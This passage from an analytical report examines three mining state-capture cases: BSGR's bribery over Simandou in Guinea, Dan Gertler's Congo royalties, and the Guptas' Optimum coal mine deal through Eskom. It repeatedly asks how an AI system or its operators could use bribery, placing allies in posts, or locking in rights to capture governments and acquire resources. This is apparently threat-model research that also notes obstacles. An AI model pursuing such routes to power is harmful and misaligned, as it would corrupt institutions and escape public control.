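against the cash received: $9.42 million / $500 million = 1.9 per cent

Vale promised BSGR about $265 and paid it about $53 for every dollar that went to Touré. If 51 per cent of the company was worth $2.5 billion, the whole company was worth $4.9 billion, and the bribe was 0.19 per cent of its value.

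These figures are rough, because Vale was buying a share of a company that also held Zogota, and the tribunal could not tell which payments to Touré were for which permits. The $9.42 million also excludes payments to other people. Touré's half-brother, whom BSGR had hired, received a $450,000 bonus in 2010. Six days after it won the blocks, BSGR wired $100,000 to a former government minister for "special consulting" that it could not document. But even if the true total were three times as high, it would be little more than 1 per cent of the headline price.

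Any serious mining investor could easily have afforded the bribe. The sale price was about twice Guinea's annual budget, yet the person who could lobby the president settled for a few million dollars. She probably didn't know what the rights would sell for, and she asked for more when she had the chance to find out. Wealth would therefore give an AI operator little advantage at this stage. Finding the right person mattered more, and Cilins was already meeting with the president in 2005.

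The ratio leaves out what came later. BSGR says it invested $160 million in Guinea, so on its own figures it was about $340 million ahead before legal costs. In 2019 the London tribunal ruled that BSGR had lied to Vale about how it obtained the rights. *Award in Guinean bribery dispute made public* (Perry, 2019) reports that the tribunal ordered BSGR to pay almost $1.25 billion in damages and $773 million in interest. The total is about four times the cash BSGR had received. BSGR had already gone into administration, a form of insolvency, in 2018. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* reports that Vale later withdrew its claim for compensation, after Steinmetz filed documents in an American court suggesting that Vale had noticed warning signs before it bought.

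The ratio of bribe to price also leaves out the risk of prison. A Geneva court convicted Steinmetz, Cilins and a director of several Steinmetz companies over the bribes, and Touré helped the FBI. People fronting for an AI system would face the same risk, which might persuade one of them to wear a microphone for investigators.

### How Guinea took the rights back

Alpha Condé, a veteran opposition leader, won the presidency in late 2010. His government passed a new mining code in 2011 and began reviewing existing mining contracts in 2012. A technical committee of 18 officials investigated, and a second committee of five ministers considered its recommendations. In October 2012 the technical committee sent BSGR's Guinean subsidiary a list of allegations. BSGR disputed the procedure and did not attend the hearing in December 2013. In April 2014 the government cancelled the permit for blocks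 1 and 2 and the Zogota concession.

BSGR then brought a case at ICSID, asking for its rights back and for compensation. In May 2022 the tribunal rejected BSGR's claims, citing "overwhelming evidence" of corruption over blocks 1 and 2, and ordered the company to pay 80 per cent of Guinea's legal costs, or $5.6 million. But the tribunal also refused to hear Guinea's claim for damages. OCCRP's *France* (2022) explains that the tribunal refused because it reasoned that the Guinean state had taken part in the scheme and could have resisted it.

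A criminal court in Geneva, where Steinmetz had lived, convicted him in January 2021 and sentenced him to five years in prison. In 2023 an appeal court cut this to three years, half of it suspended, and overturned a forgery conviction, but upheld an order to pay 50 million Swiss francs. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence on 24 March 2025 but sent the payment order back to Geneva for reconsideration, Public Eye reports. Guinea had fought for years to join the case as a victim, but withdrew in 2019 after settling with Steinmetz. Public Eye lists no assets recovered in the case.

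Guinea thus recovered the hills but got no damages for the bribery. It also depended heavily on outsiders. American agents made the recordings, Swiss prosecutors traced the payments, and the African Legal Support Facility, which helps African governments with complex legal disputes, supported Guinea's defence, as its *Landmark victory for the Republic of Guinea in multi-billion dollar investment arbitration* describes. Guinea's own authorities held two local BSGR employees for more than seven months in 2013, and a West African regional court later ordered Guinea to compensate them for arbitrary detention.

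The first step toward BSGR losing its permit was a change of president, which foreign prosecutors could not bring about. If Conté had lived another ten years, or if a friendly successor had followed him, BSGR might still have the permit.

### Was this an obsolescing bargain?

A company that has not yet built anything can walk away, so a government that wants a mine has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has paid for a pit and a railway, it will keep operating under much worse terms as long as it covers its running costs. The government can then raise taxes, demand shares or take over the mine. This shift in bargaining power is called the obsolescing bargain.

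By Guinea's own account, President Condé offered in February 2011 to approve BSGR's deal with Vale in return for half the sale price, or $1.25 billion. BSGR calls this extortion and argues that the later review singled it out because it refused to pay. Guinea answers that the committees properly reviewed all 19 mining projects in the country. The finding that BSGR paid bribes doesn't settle the dispute, because Condé could have had a good case against the company and still have wanted money.

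But the investors had sunk very little by then. BSGR's $160 million and the $750 million Vale spent developing the concessions come to less than 5 per cent of the roughly $20 billion the whole project eventually cost. Rio Tinto had also lost the same blocks before building a mine. The Vale deal had changed the situation by showing everyone what the rights were worth. A government that cancels an unused licence loses no ore production or tax revenue, and it can offer the deposit to someone else. The obsolescing bargain therefore explains neither cancellation well.

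Simandou suggests that a licence is also vulnerable to cancellation before the holder builds anything, and that bribery makes it more vulnerable. If BSGR had obtained its licence honestly, it could have asked a tribunal for compensation for the cancellation. Because BSGR had paid for influence, Guinea could cancel the licence without paying anything, and any later government could have done the same.

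The obsolescing bargain should apply more strongly from now on. Guinea insisted that developers build a railway across the country, although the route to a port in Liberia was much shorter, according to *BSGR to pay Guinea $5.6 million after losing case over Simandou*, a report by the trade site Mining.com. The new owners depend on more than 600 kilometres of railway that they cannot move, all of it inside Guinea.

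### From permit to ore

BSGR's 2008 permit gave it the right to look for ore in blocks 1 and 2, and to develop a mine there once it had completed a feasibility study. The first cargo from Simandou, 200,000 tonnes bound for China, left port on 2 December 2025 (S&P Global, 2026), almost 17 years after BSGR won the permit.

Even this ore probably did not come from BSGR's old blocks, 1 and 2. Rio Tinto's *Simandou’s first iron ore ship sails from Guinea* (2025) announced the first shipment by SimFer, the joint venture that mines blocks 3 and 4. A Chinese-backed consortium now holds blocks 1 and 2. *Chinese-backed Simandou iron ore project in Guinea completes full commissioning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the consortium finished commissioning its mine, railway and port facilities only in November 2026.

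Most of the delay probably had more to do with the cost and remoteness of the deposit than with the bribery. Blocks 3 and 4, which BSGR never held, took even longer than the blocks it did hold. Rio Tinto got its first permits there in 1997, 28 years before the ship sailed. The comparison isn't perfect, because both halves of the deposit use the same railway and a dispute over one could have held up the other.

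Output grew quickly once the railway opened. Guinea shipped more than 22 million tonnes of iron ore in the first ten and a half months of 2026 and became the world's third-largest exporter in October, according to MarineLink's *Guinea Leaps to Third-largest Iron Ore Exporter* (2026). Advanced AI might have built the line much faster, but it could not have started while the government and the licence holder were disputing who owned the hills. That dispute alone lasted more than three years, from the first meetings with Condé to the cancellation in 2014.

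BSGR made its money without producing any ore, by selling the licence to a company that hoped to mine it. A licence obtained through bribery can pay off within two years for someone who wants cash. An AI operator that wanted the iron itself would have had to keep the licence through several changes of government and help pay for a $20 billion project.

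## Democratic Republic of the Congo: Dan Gertler's mining rights

Dan Gertler, an Israeli businessman, acquired stakes in some of the world's richest copper and cobalt deposits while his friend Joseph Kabila was president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 2001 to 2019. Companies linked to Gertler bought the stakes cheaply from state-owned firms and sold several of them to multinational miners. In Guinea, BSGR's ally at the palace lost her influence when President Conté died, within weeks of the company winning its permit. Gertler, however, was still collecting a share of the sales of two of Congo's largest mines as of June 2026, more than seven years after Kabila left office. He has always denied corruption.

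### How to become a gatekeeper

Most of the assets belonged to Gécamines, the state mining company, which held shares in joint ventures with foreign firms and could award some rights directly. A president with influence over such a company can transfer mining rights without changing a law or holding an auction. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Fourteen Entities Affiliated with Corrupt Businessman Dan Gertler* (2018) describes Gertler as using his close friendship with Kabila to act as a middleman, so that some multinationals had to go through him to do business with the state. Gertler's case fits the broad definition of capture better than BSGR's single permit does, because his influence lasted for years and covered many decisions.

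Gertler benefited early from the friendship. ICIJ's *US sanctions mining magnate accused of corruption in the Congo* reports that United Nations investigators alleged as early as 2001 that a company Gertler owned had received a diamond monopoly, and that he had agreed to exchange diamonds for weapons for the Congolese army. Gertler rejected the findings. Leaked documents later showed that the Swiss commodities group Glencore had discussed appointing him to negotiate with Congolese officials who were resisting a copper deal. Glencore lent $45 million to a company he controlled while he helped to secure the deal. Glencore denied wrongdoing, but in 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to a bribery conspiracy that covered Congo and several other countries. Gertler's lawyers sent ICIJ a 33-page letter calling the accusations of crime false.

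Global Witness reports allegations that Gertler paid Congolese officials millions of dollars in bribes. The Treasury's accusation is weaker evidence than the arbitral award against BSGR, because the Treasury can impose sanctions without proving its case at trial.

Gertler needed political access much more than he needed money, as the sale of a smaller copper and cobalt company, SMKK, shows. Gécamines owned half of SMKK. The mining group ENRC owned the other half and had the right to buy first if Gécamines sold, but gave up that right. In December 2009 ENRC paid $25 million to Emerald Star, a Gertler-linked company in the British Virgin Islands, for an option to buy the Gécamines half, which Emerald Star did not yet own. Emerald Star bought the shares in February 2010 for $15 million, and in June ENRC paid it another $50 million for them. The option fee alone covered Emerald Star's purchase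 from the state, with $10 million left over. An AI operator with plenty of money but no political access in Kinshasa would have been in ENRC's position rather than Gertler's.

### The Mutanda and Kansuki stakes

On 28 March 2011 Gécamines sold 20 per cent of the Mutanda copper and cobalt mine to one Gertler company for $120 million, and 25 per cent of the Kansuki concession to another for $17 million. Glencore part-owned both ventures. Its partner companies had the right to buy first but waived it.

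Five commercial valuations put the Mutanda stake at $634 million on average, and two put the Kansuki stake at $133 million. The state therefore received

($120 million + $17 million) / ($634 million + $133 million) = 18 per cent

of the estimated value. The two ventures merged in 2013, and in February 2017 Gertler sold Glencore his 31 per cent of the merged company for at least $922 million. Congo is Not for Sale, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in a 2021 analysis published by RAID, a British human rights group, that the earlier valuations were therefore too low.

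That conclusion is doubtful. A 20 per cent stake in one company and a 25 per cent stake in another cannot become a 31 per cent stake when the companies merge. Gertler's holding company, Fleurette, already owned half of the company that held the rest of Kansuki, so some of what he sold in 2017 had not belonged to Gécamines in 2011. The shares that had belonged to Gécamines made up between 20 and 25 per cent of the merged company and were worth about $595 million to $744 million at the 2017 price. That is between 3 and 22 per cent below the 2011 valuations, which total $767 million. Even so, Gécamines had received less than a quarter of what the shares sold for six years later, and Gertler also kept the right to royalties from the mine.

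Gertler said such comparisons ignored the hundreds of millions of dollars he had invested in Mutanda. The coalition replies that he was a "carried partner", meaning Glencore lent him his share of the costs and he repaid the loan from the mine's later earnings. Those repayments still cost him money. But Gécamines had the same arrangement before it sold its shares, so it could have kept them without raising money to develop the mine.

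### How much did Congo lose?

The best-known estimate comes from the Africa Progress Panel, led by former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan. In 2013 it examined five deals between state companies and offshore firms linked to Fleurette. According to Global Witness, the panel compared what the offshore firms paid for the assets with what they resold them for, or with the average of commercial valuations where it had no resale price.

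| Asset | Paid to the state ($ million) | Resale price or valuation ($ million) | Gap ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolwezi (70 per cent) and Comide | 63.5 | 685.8 (resale) | 622.3 |
| Mutanda (20 per cent) | 120.0 | 633.6 (valuation) | 513.6 |
| Kansuki (25 per cent) | 17.0 | 133.0 (valuation) | 116.0 |
| SMKK (50 per cent) | 15.0 | 75.0 (resale) | 60.0 |
| Sodifor | 60.0 | 103.0 (part resale, part valuation) | 43.0 |
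| Total | 275.5 | 1,630.4 | 1,354.9 |

The panel put the total at $1.36 billion, almost twice what Congo spent on health and education in 2012. Fleurette accused the panel of "basic errors" and said Congo had gained from better terms in the new joint ventures. Gécamines argued in 2018 that the valuations were several times too high.

The objection to the valuations applies to Mutanda and Kansuki, which make up nearly half of the total, but not to Kolwezi and Comide, where ENRC paid almost eleven times what the state had received. Even there, the gap is better evidence of what the middleman gained than of what an honest auction would have raised. Gécamines had just cancelled another company's contract at Kolwezi, so outsiders might have bid little for rights the previous holder was likely to contest. ENRC may also have paid partly for Gertler's goodwill.

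The coalition Congo is Not for Sale redid the calculation in 2021 and included more deals, among them an oil block. It added up what Gertler had received from each asset, including royalties, and subtracted what he had paid, which gave a loss of $1.95 billion. It then forecast that he would collect another $1.76 billion in royalties by 2039, for a headline total of $3.71 billion. That total overstates the loss in 2021, because future royalties are worth less than the same amount of money today. The coalition put their present value at $711 million, which would bring the total to about $2.66 billion.

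In remarks quoted in Friends of the Congo's *US Sanctions Israeli Billionaire Dan Gertler Over Dealings In Congo*, Gertler defended his role by saying that Congo needed people who "put billions in the ground", because without them "the resources are worth nothing". Congo did need investors, but at SMKK and Kolwezi the investor was ENRC. Under a deal in August 2010, ENRC even covered the $60 million that the Gertler companies owed Gécamines for Kolwezi.

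### From shares to royalties

A mining royalty is a payment based on what a mine produces or sells, and it normally goes to the state or a state company. Gécamines transferred its royalties from three large mines to Gertler's companies under contracts signed between 2011 and 2017. Glencore runs two of the mines, Mutanda and Kamoto Copper Company (KCC). The third, Metalkol, is the former Kolwezi project and belongs to ERG (previously called ENRC).

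Gertler's companies lent money to Gécamines from December 2012, and from 2013 they collected Gécamines' royalty of 2.5 per cent of KCC's net sales as repayment. Gécamines had repaid the loans by October 2015, but Gertler kept the royalty. His lawyers said he had paid $150 million for it by reducing what Gécamines owed him. The coalition doubts this, because a reduction of that size would have cleared the debt in 2014. Gertler paid $55 million for the Metalkol royalty in June 2017. ERG says it never consented to that transfer.

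A royalty is much harder to take away than a mine. The obsolescing bargain works against companies that have sunk money into pits and plants, and a royalty holder has made no such investment. *Congo Seals Glencore's Mine Offices Over $3 Billion Claim* (Ncube, 2026) reported in July 2026 that agents had sealed KCC's offices in the city of Kolwezi in a tax dispute while production continued. Glencore bore the pressure, while Gertler's royalty depended only on the mine's sales. The government could not stop those sales to hurt him without losing its own revenue from the mine.

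The multinationals also had a reason not to want the old deals reopened. Glencore's extra Mutanda shares can be traced back to Gertler's purchase from Gécamines, and ERG's ownership of Metalkol to a similar purchase. If Congo annulled those sales as corrupt, Glencore's and ERG's rights would be in doubt too.

Gertler could not have done any of this without his friend Kabila. He acquired the shares and the royalties while Kabila was in office, and the last of the royalty contracts came only about eighteen months before Kabila stepped down. If Kabila had lost power in 2010, Gertler would have had few of the contracts that protect him now. Anyone who captures a government through one friendship has to turn it into rights that other people will honour before the friend leaves office, and Gertler had an unusually long time to do so.

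### Sanctions, and a licence to escape them

In December 2017 the United States sanctioned Gertler, 19 companies and one associate under the Global Magnitsky programme, which targets corruption and serious human rights abuse. It added 14 more companies in June 2018. The sanctions froze any property they had within American jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with them. Such sanctions can also do damage far outside the United States, because banks around the world need access to dollars.

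Glencore stopped paying the royalties, and Gertler's representatives claimed about $3 billion in damages from it. They settled in June 2018, when Glencore agreed to resume payment in a currency other than the dollar. The coalition later estimated that Gertler was entitled to $238 million in royalties from 2018 to 2020, or about $217,000 a day. The sanctions made his money harder to use, but his contracts remained in force.

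Gertler also tried to have the sanctions eased. *License No. GLOMAG-2021-371648-1* (2021), from the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), is addressed to his lawyers and cites a submission of 3 December 2020 made on his behalf. OFAC granted the licence on 15 January 2021, five days before Donald Trump's first term ended. It unfroze some of his money and let his companies back into the American financial system. ICIJ reports that the decision surprised US officials and followed a lobbying effort involving the lawyer Alan Dershowitz.

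The Biden administration revoked the licence on 8 March. In a statement published by CREW (2023), an American ethics watchdog, the State Department called the licence inconsistent with US interests in fighting corruption. OCCRP's *US Reimposes Sanctions on Billionaire Mining Tycoon* (2021) points out that Gertler had by then had more than a month to move his money. Officials who can impose a sanction at their discretion can also lift it, so a captor who has lost his patron abroad may look for help in Washington.

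### Kabila's successor settles

Félix Tshisekedi became president in January 2019 and governed at first in coalition with Kabila's allies. In December 2021, the US Treasury sanctioned another Gertler associate and 12 entities for supporting Gertler, in coordination with Tshisekedi's officials, according to the law firm Willkie (2021).

Two months later Congo settled with Gertler. He agreed to return largely undeveloped oil and mining rights that the government valued at about $2 billion, but he kept his royalties from KCC, Mutanda and Metalkol, which were among the biggest mines in the country. Guinea's new government had cancelled BSGR's rights outright, but BSGR had no working mine and no multinational was paying it a royalty. Tshisekedi's decision to settle also made Gertler's royalties harder to challenge, because they no longer rested only on contracts from the Kabila years.

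Foreign prosecutors did not undo the deals either. Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its corruption investigation of ENRC in 2023 for lack of usable evidence. The office and ENRC have since settled the litigation that grew out of it, according to RAID's *The ENRC corruption saga is over* (2026).

### The sale of Glencore's mines

In February 2026 Glencore signed a non-binding agreement to sell 40 per cent of its interests in KCC and Mutanda to the Orion Critical Mineral Consortium. The deal values the two operations at about $9 billion, including debt. The US government, which sanctioned Gertler, helped found the consortium through its International Development Finance Corporation. The other founders are an investment firm and an Abu Dhabi state fund.

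KCC and Mutanda owe the royalties themselves, so selling shares in the companies does not cancel the royalties. If the deal closes, an American agency will have money in mines that pay Gertler, with whom Americans generally may not do business. In June 2026 the agency added $900 million to the $600 million it had already put into the consortium. Jim Wormington of Human Rights Watch, writing in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), warned that Washington might ease the sanctions on Gertler to help the deal through. His old contracts would then have given the US government a reason to drop its main penalty against him. The warning is not evidence that officials have decided to ease the sanctions.

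The buyers still have no final agreement. In October, Oskar Lewnowski, head of Orion Resource Partners, the investment firm that co-founded the consortium, said the deal was in its final stages (MiningMX, *US-backed group nears completion of Glencore Congo mine deal*, 2026). On 7 December, Glencore's chief executive, Gary Nagle, said he hoped to conclude it by the end of March 2027. *Glencore aims for March milestone in $9bn DRC copper deal* (Peyper, 2026) attributes the delay to Ebola travel restrictions, which hampered the buyers' checks, and to changes in metal prices.

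Orion would also get the right to decide who buys its share of the copper and cobalt, a right that Gertler's royalties do not give him. Gertler gave up his stake in Mutanda but kept an income from it. Royalties suit someone who captures a government for money, but an AI operator that needed the metal would still have to buy it on the market or, like Orion, negotiate for a share of the mine's output.

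## South Africa: the Gupta family and the Optimum coal mine

In April 2016 Tegeta, a company that the Gupta family and its business partners controlled, bought the Optimum coal mine from Glencore. It paid R2.15 billion, or roughly $150 million, for the mine and some related coal assets. Eskom, the state electricity company, provided almost a third of the money the day before Tegeta paid.

BSGR and Gertler had each used a president's favour to get mining rights cheaply from the state. The Guptas wanted a mine that already belonged to a private company, Glencore, so they needed Glencore to sell and they needed the money to buy it. They got both because their allies ran the state bodies that Optimum depended on.

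The main evidence is in *The Capture of Eskom*, part of the report of the State Capture Commission, a public inquiry led by the judge Raymond Zondo and often called the Zondo Commission. Zondo could question witnesses and obtain emails and bank records, but he could not convict anyone, and he settled disputed facts on the balance of probabilities. The Gupta brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh (known as Tony), left the country and refused to testify. According to the commission's *The Public Funds Diverted to the Gupta Enterprise through State Capture*, Tegeta's owners included President Jacob Zuma's son Duduzane, who indirectly held about 13 per cent.

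### Allies at Eskom

The government is Eskom's only shareholder, and the minister of public enterprises appoints its directors. In March 2015 the board suspended four senior executives in one day, supposedly to clear the way for an independent inquiry. The day before, Matshela Koko, one of the four, had met Salim Essa, a close associate of the Guptas, to discuss who should fill the posts. Koko returned to work in July. The other three left Eskom with payments totalling about R18 million.

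The chairman, Zola Tsotsi, was the next to lose his post. He testified that Tony Gupta had complained in February that he was not supporting the family's business, and had told him "we are the ones who can take you out". On 19 March, at 11.40 p.m., the board asked Tsotsi to leave the room so that it could discuss his removal. Almost four hours earlier, the head of the Guptas' newspaper had emailed Essa a draft press statement in the board's name, announcing that the board had removed Tsotsi "yesterday". Zondo treated the email as proof that outsiders were directing the board, and an innocent explanation seems unlikely.

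In April, Brian Molefe, a friend of the Guptas who ran the state transport company Transnet, became Eskom's acting chief executive. Anoj Singh followed him from Transnet to become Eskom's finance chief. Eskom did not advertise either job. One witness said Essa had told him in 2014 that Molefe would get the chief executive job.

### Putting pressure on the owner

Optimum sent coal to Eskom's Hendrina power station by conveyor belt, under a contract from 1993 that fixed the price until the end of 2018. By 2013 the mine was losing about R150 on every tonne it sold to Eskom, or R829 million a year. In March 2015, after long talks, Eskom's managers recommended a new price of R442 a tonne, which would cover the mine's costs but leave no profit.

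The board left the decision to Molefe, who had been in the job for less than a week. He ended the talks, held Glencore to the old price of about R150 a tonne, and demanded R2.17 billion in penalties for substandard coal. Eskom's lawyers had doubted the size of that claim since 2013. His letter reached Glencore on 22 June 2015. On 1 July an anonymous bidder, which turned out to be a Gupta company, offered to buy the mine.

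In August Optimum entered business rescue, a South African procedure in which outside administrators try to save a failing company. Other buyers were interested, but no sale could work without Eskom's consent. Molefe told one of them, Phembani, that it would have to take on the whole R2.17 billion penalty claim.

Glencore also depended on the mining ministry. Ngoako Ramatlhodi, then minister of mineral resources, testified that Molefe and Eskom's new chairman, Ben Ngubane, asked him on about 1 September to suspend all of Glencore's mining licences. Ramatlhodi said that when he asked for time, Ngubane replied that he had to brief Zuma before the president flew out that afternoon. The ministry's top civil servant, who was in the room, confirmed the main points of Ramatlhodi's account.

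Three weeks later Zuma moved Ramatlhodi to another ministry. His replacement, Mosebenzi Zwane, was a provincial politician with no background in mining who had entered parliament that month. Somebody had sent Zwane's CV to Tony Gupta on 1 August, and Gupta had forwarded it to Duduzane Zuma.

On 25 November Ajay Gupta offered R1 billion for Optimum's parent company. Glencore refused the next day because the offer would not cover the R2.5 billion the business owed its banks. That afternoon the ministry ordered another Glencore colliery to stop work on safety grounds, and issued three more such orders over the next four days. The chief inspector of mines said one of Zwane's advisers had summoned him on 27 November and told him to have Glencore's mines inspected that weekend. The adviser mentioned safety complaints but could give no details.

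### The minister's trip to Zurich

The pressure failed at first. Glencore decided on 29 November to keep funding Optimum until the contract ended, and told Koko so on 1 December. Eskom would get its coal at the old price, which was everything it had asked for.

That same day, Zwane was in Zurich to see Glencore's chief executive, Ivan Glasenberg. On 2 December he opened a meeting between Glasenberg, Tony Gupta and Essa, spoke about the importance of jobs at the mine, and left. The others then agreed on a price of R2.15 billion, and Glencore added R400 million to clear the bank debt. According to Glasenberg, Zwane had introduced Essa as his own adviser. Zwane then flew to India on the Guptas' private jet.

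Glencore's reasons for selling after all are not entirely clear. The safety orders had shown that the ministry could hurt Glencore's other mines. But the Guptas had more than doubled their offer, and the deal would release Glencore's side from its guarantee to Eskom and therefore from the penalty claim.

### What Eskom approved and what it paid

Tegeta had to convince Optimum's banks that it could afford the mine. On 8 December 2015 Koko and Singh asked Eskom's directors to approve by email, by noon the next day, an advance payment of R1.68 billion for coal. They said that Hendrina's supply was at risk, although Glencore had told Koko a week earlier that it would keep the mine going. The directors agreed.

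Eskom never paid this money. Shortly after midnight on 10 December, someone using the name "Business Man" emailed Koko the terms of a bank guarantee. Zondo identified the sender as Essa. Singh signed a guarantee that day for the full R1.68 billion, more than twice what even the board could approve without a minister's consent.

Tegeta never drew on the guarantee, but used it to get a letter in which the Bank of Baroda promised to pay the R2.15 billion if certain conditions were met. The letter was only partly successful. Tegeta would not let the mine's administrators or banks keep a copy, and the banks withheld their consent.

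By April 2016 Tegeta was still R600 million short. Glencore declined to wait for the money, and on 11 April the banks refused to lend it. Tegeta learned of the refusal at about 3 p.m., and at 4.28 p.m. it emailed Eskom a draft offer to supply coal in return for about R650 million up front. At 9.04 p.m. four members of Eskom's tender committee met by telephone, and within 28 minutes they authorised Singh to arrange an advance, subject to a discount and a guarantee. The committee already had a meeting scheduled for 13 April, the day Tegeta's payment fell due. Eskom paid Tegeta on the 13th, and Tegeta paid for the mine the next day.

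| Eskom's help to Tegeta | What Eskom approved | What was actually paid |
|---|---|---|
| Advance of December 2015 | R1.68 billion | Nothing; it became a guarantee that Tegeta never drew on |
| Advance of April 2016 | R659.6 million | R659.6 million, to Tegeta |
| Settlement of the R2.17 billion penalty claim, March 2017 | R255.4 million due from Tegeta | About R122 million, by Tegeta |

The April advance of R659.6 million covered 31 per cent of the R2.15 billion price. Other public money arrived indirectly, through two firms that lent Tegeta a total of R256.5 million from consulting work at Transnet. Paul Holden, an investigator who traced the payments for the inquiry, concluded that R1.8 billion of the roughly R2.08 billion that Tegeta transferred came from crime.

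The penalty settlement was less generous than it looks, because an Eskom finance manager could calculate only R1.17 billion in penalties, and Eskom could not have claimed all of that. But Eskom had demanded the full penalty from Glencore and told Phembani that it would have to pay it too.

### How the accused explain it

Zwane said that he went to Zurich to save some 3,000 jobs and that the safety orders were routine. He claimed that his ministry issued more of them to Optimum under Tegeta than to any other mine. Zondo rejected the jobs explanation because Glasenberg had told Zwane that Glencore would keep the mine open. Zwane also failed to answer a plea for help from Exxaro, another mining company, when about 1,200 jobs were at stake at its Arnot mine.

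Molefe argued that Glencore should have studied the contract before it bought Optimum, and that Eskom was entitled to enforce it. One Eskom director with long experience in electricity agreed that Glencore had been careless. But after the sale to Tegeta, Eskom repeatedly gave the new owner relief from the same contract, saying it worried the mine might go bankrupt. At a press conference in July 2016, Molefe defended the April advance by saying that the Guptas' banks had closed their accounts and Tegeta needed cash, which does not explain why Eskom needed the coal.

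Molefe and Ngubane also disputed Ramatlhodi's account. They said they had asked him to lift a suspension at Optimum, but the ministry had already lifted it in early August, weeks before they met. Koko denied working for the Guptas and said he had believed "Business Man" was Ngubane. Singh said he had sent Eskom's documents to outside consultants for financial advice. The State Capture Commission rejected Koko's account as false and found that Singh knew what the April money was for.

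### More than a bribe could buy

BSGR paid a president's wife for help with a few decisions, whereas an appointee on a state salary can keep making useful decisions for years. Zondo found that some of the officials also received benefits such as flights and hotels, but these were tiny compared with what Eskom paid out.

Control of several posts also let the Guptas combine powers that no single body held. Eskom could deprive the mine of cash, turn away rival buyers and then help the favoured buyer to pay. The ministry could stop work at Glencore's other mines and approve the transfer of the mining rights. An operator of an AI system could use the same method to get an asset that its owner does not want to sell, with less money than an honest purchase would need.

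Capture like this does need a lot of people. Zondo lists 21 people as implicated in the purchase and the advances: ten Eskom directors, seven Eskom executives and managers, Zwane, two of Zwane's advisers and a senior mining official. He also blames Zuma and Lynne Brown, the minister of public enterprises, which brings the total to 23. This leaves out the Guptas' own staff and at least two private consultants who helped to write Eskom's documents.

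Far fewer than 23 people had to understand the plan. Zondo found that Zwane, Molefe, Koko and Singh knowingly helped the Guptas get the mine, and that Eskom's company secretary, Suzanne Daniels, also knew what was happening. He criticised many directors for approving large sums without asking obvious questions. A few willing people in the right jobs were enough, as long as the president put them there and their colleagues went along. Software could have written the draft press statement or the terms of the guarantee, but only Zuma could appoint Zwane as a minister.

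### The people who refused

Some officials resisted from the beginning, and several lost their posts. Ramatlhodi lost his ministry, and Norman Baloyi, the only Eskom director to oppose the suspensions, lost his seat. Nhlanhla Nene, the finance minister, also refused to cooperate with the Guptas, and Zuma dismissed him on 9 December 2015, the day Eskom's board approved the R1.68 billion.

These refusals did not stop the Guptas from acquiring Optimum, because the president could replace anyone who refused. The National Treasury was able to block a R2.9 billion increase in Tegeta's contract to supply coal from a different mine, because Eskom needed the Treasury's approval. Several of those who had refused, including Ramatlhodi and Baloyi, later gave evidence to Zondo.

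### Journalists, the Public Protector and the courts

Reporters uncovered the story within weeks of the sale. In June 2016 the newspaper *City Press* revealed that Eskom was paying Tegeta R470 a tonne, before transport, for coal delivered to another power station. Eskom had refused to pay Glencore R442 a tonne for coal from the same mine, though the contracts differed, so the two prices are not strictly comparable. According to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022), one of Optimum's administrators first heard of the April advance from a television programme, *Carte Blanche*, and reported it to the Hawks, a police unit for serious crime. In 2017 journalists published the GuptaLeaks, a large collection of leaked emails from the Guptas' businesses. Gupta emails later helped Zondo trace Zwane's travels after the Zurich meeting.

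The Public Protector is an ombudsman with constitutionally guaranteed independence. Thuli Madonsela, who held the post until October 2016, focused her last major report, *State of Capture*, on the Optimum purchase and called for a judicial inquiry. Zuma challenged her in the High Court and lost in December 2017, and the inquiry, known as the Zondo Commission, started work the following year. Without that judgment, Zuma might have delayed the inquiry for much longer or chosen the judge himself.

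Exposure alone did not stop Eskom from helping Tegeta. Eskom agreed to the cheap penalty settlement five months after Madonsela's report, and it was still easing the terms of the coal contract on 20 January 2018.

A labour court also protected Koko, who was on the other side. When the cabinet told Eskom to remove him in January 2018, the court barred Eskom from dismissing him unlawfully. Zondo agreed that the order was unlawful, because it required Eskom to dismiss Koko without a fair hearing. Koko resigned the next month, before any witness had testified at his disciplinary hearing.

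### Banks and the ruling party

South African banks could act faster than judges because they did not have to prove a crime. Several closed the Guptas' accounts, and Zwane led a committee of ministers that pressed the banks to reopen them. Standard Bank also resisted a request to transfer about R1.7 billion to the Guptas' main company from money set aside to restore the land at Optimum after mining. New trustees approved the transfer, and then the minister did too. The bank responded by ending its services to the mine. The Bank of Baroda kept the Guptas in business for a while, but when Optimum failed again in 2018, one of the mine's directors blamed the closed accounts.

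Eskom's own lenders had even more power. The company had been unable to borrow since July 2017 and needed R20 billion in February and March 2018. Cyril Ramaphosa, then deputy president, testified that some lenders were considering recalling their loans, and that the Johannesburg stock exchange might suspend Eskom's bonds. On 19 January 2018 he met Zuma and two ministers, and they agreed Eskom needed new leadership. The government announced a new board the next day.

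Ramaphosa was in a strong position because he had won the leadership of the ruling African National Congress (ANC) in December 2017, defeating Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, whom Zuma supported, by 2,440 votes to 2,261. Zuma resigned as president in February 2018 under pressure from the party. If 90 delegates had switched their votes, an ally of Zuma would have led the party that controlled Eskom, despite the press reports, Madonsela's findings and the closed bank accounts.

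Competition within the ANC therefore seems to have decided the timing, although the scandal probably helped Ramaphosa win. The party deserves only limited credit. Zondo asked where the ANC, the cabinet and parliament had been while the Guptas took control of Eskom, and called their inaction a "complete dereliction of duty".

### Prosecutions and the fate of the mine

In the next volume of the State Capture Commission's *The Capture of Eskom*, Zondo recommended that prosecutors consider charges against Singh, Koko and other Eskom officials over the April advance and the guarantee, and against the directors who had supported the payment.

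By the end of 2023 no court had convicted anyone over the purchase of Optimum. Prosecutors had charged several of the main figures in other cases: Molefe and Singh over contracts at Transnet, Zwane over a dairy project in his home province, and Koko over a contract at a different Eskom power station. A court struck Koko's case off its list in November 2023 because the prosecution had taken too long. Police in Dubai arrested Atul and Tony Gupta in 2022, but in 2023 the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite them.

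The family lost control of the mine much sooner. Optimum went back into business rescue on 20 February 2018, 22 months after Tegeta took over, and stopped production. Hendrina, which got all its coal from Optimum, was immediately 400,000 tonnes short. Bringing coal in by truck cost Eskom about R602 a tonne by the end of 2018. An Eskom offer that Molefe had rejected in 2015 would have cost about R576 by then, so rejecting it did not save money.

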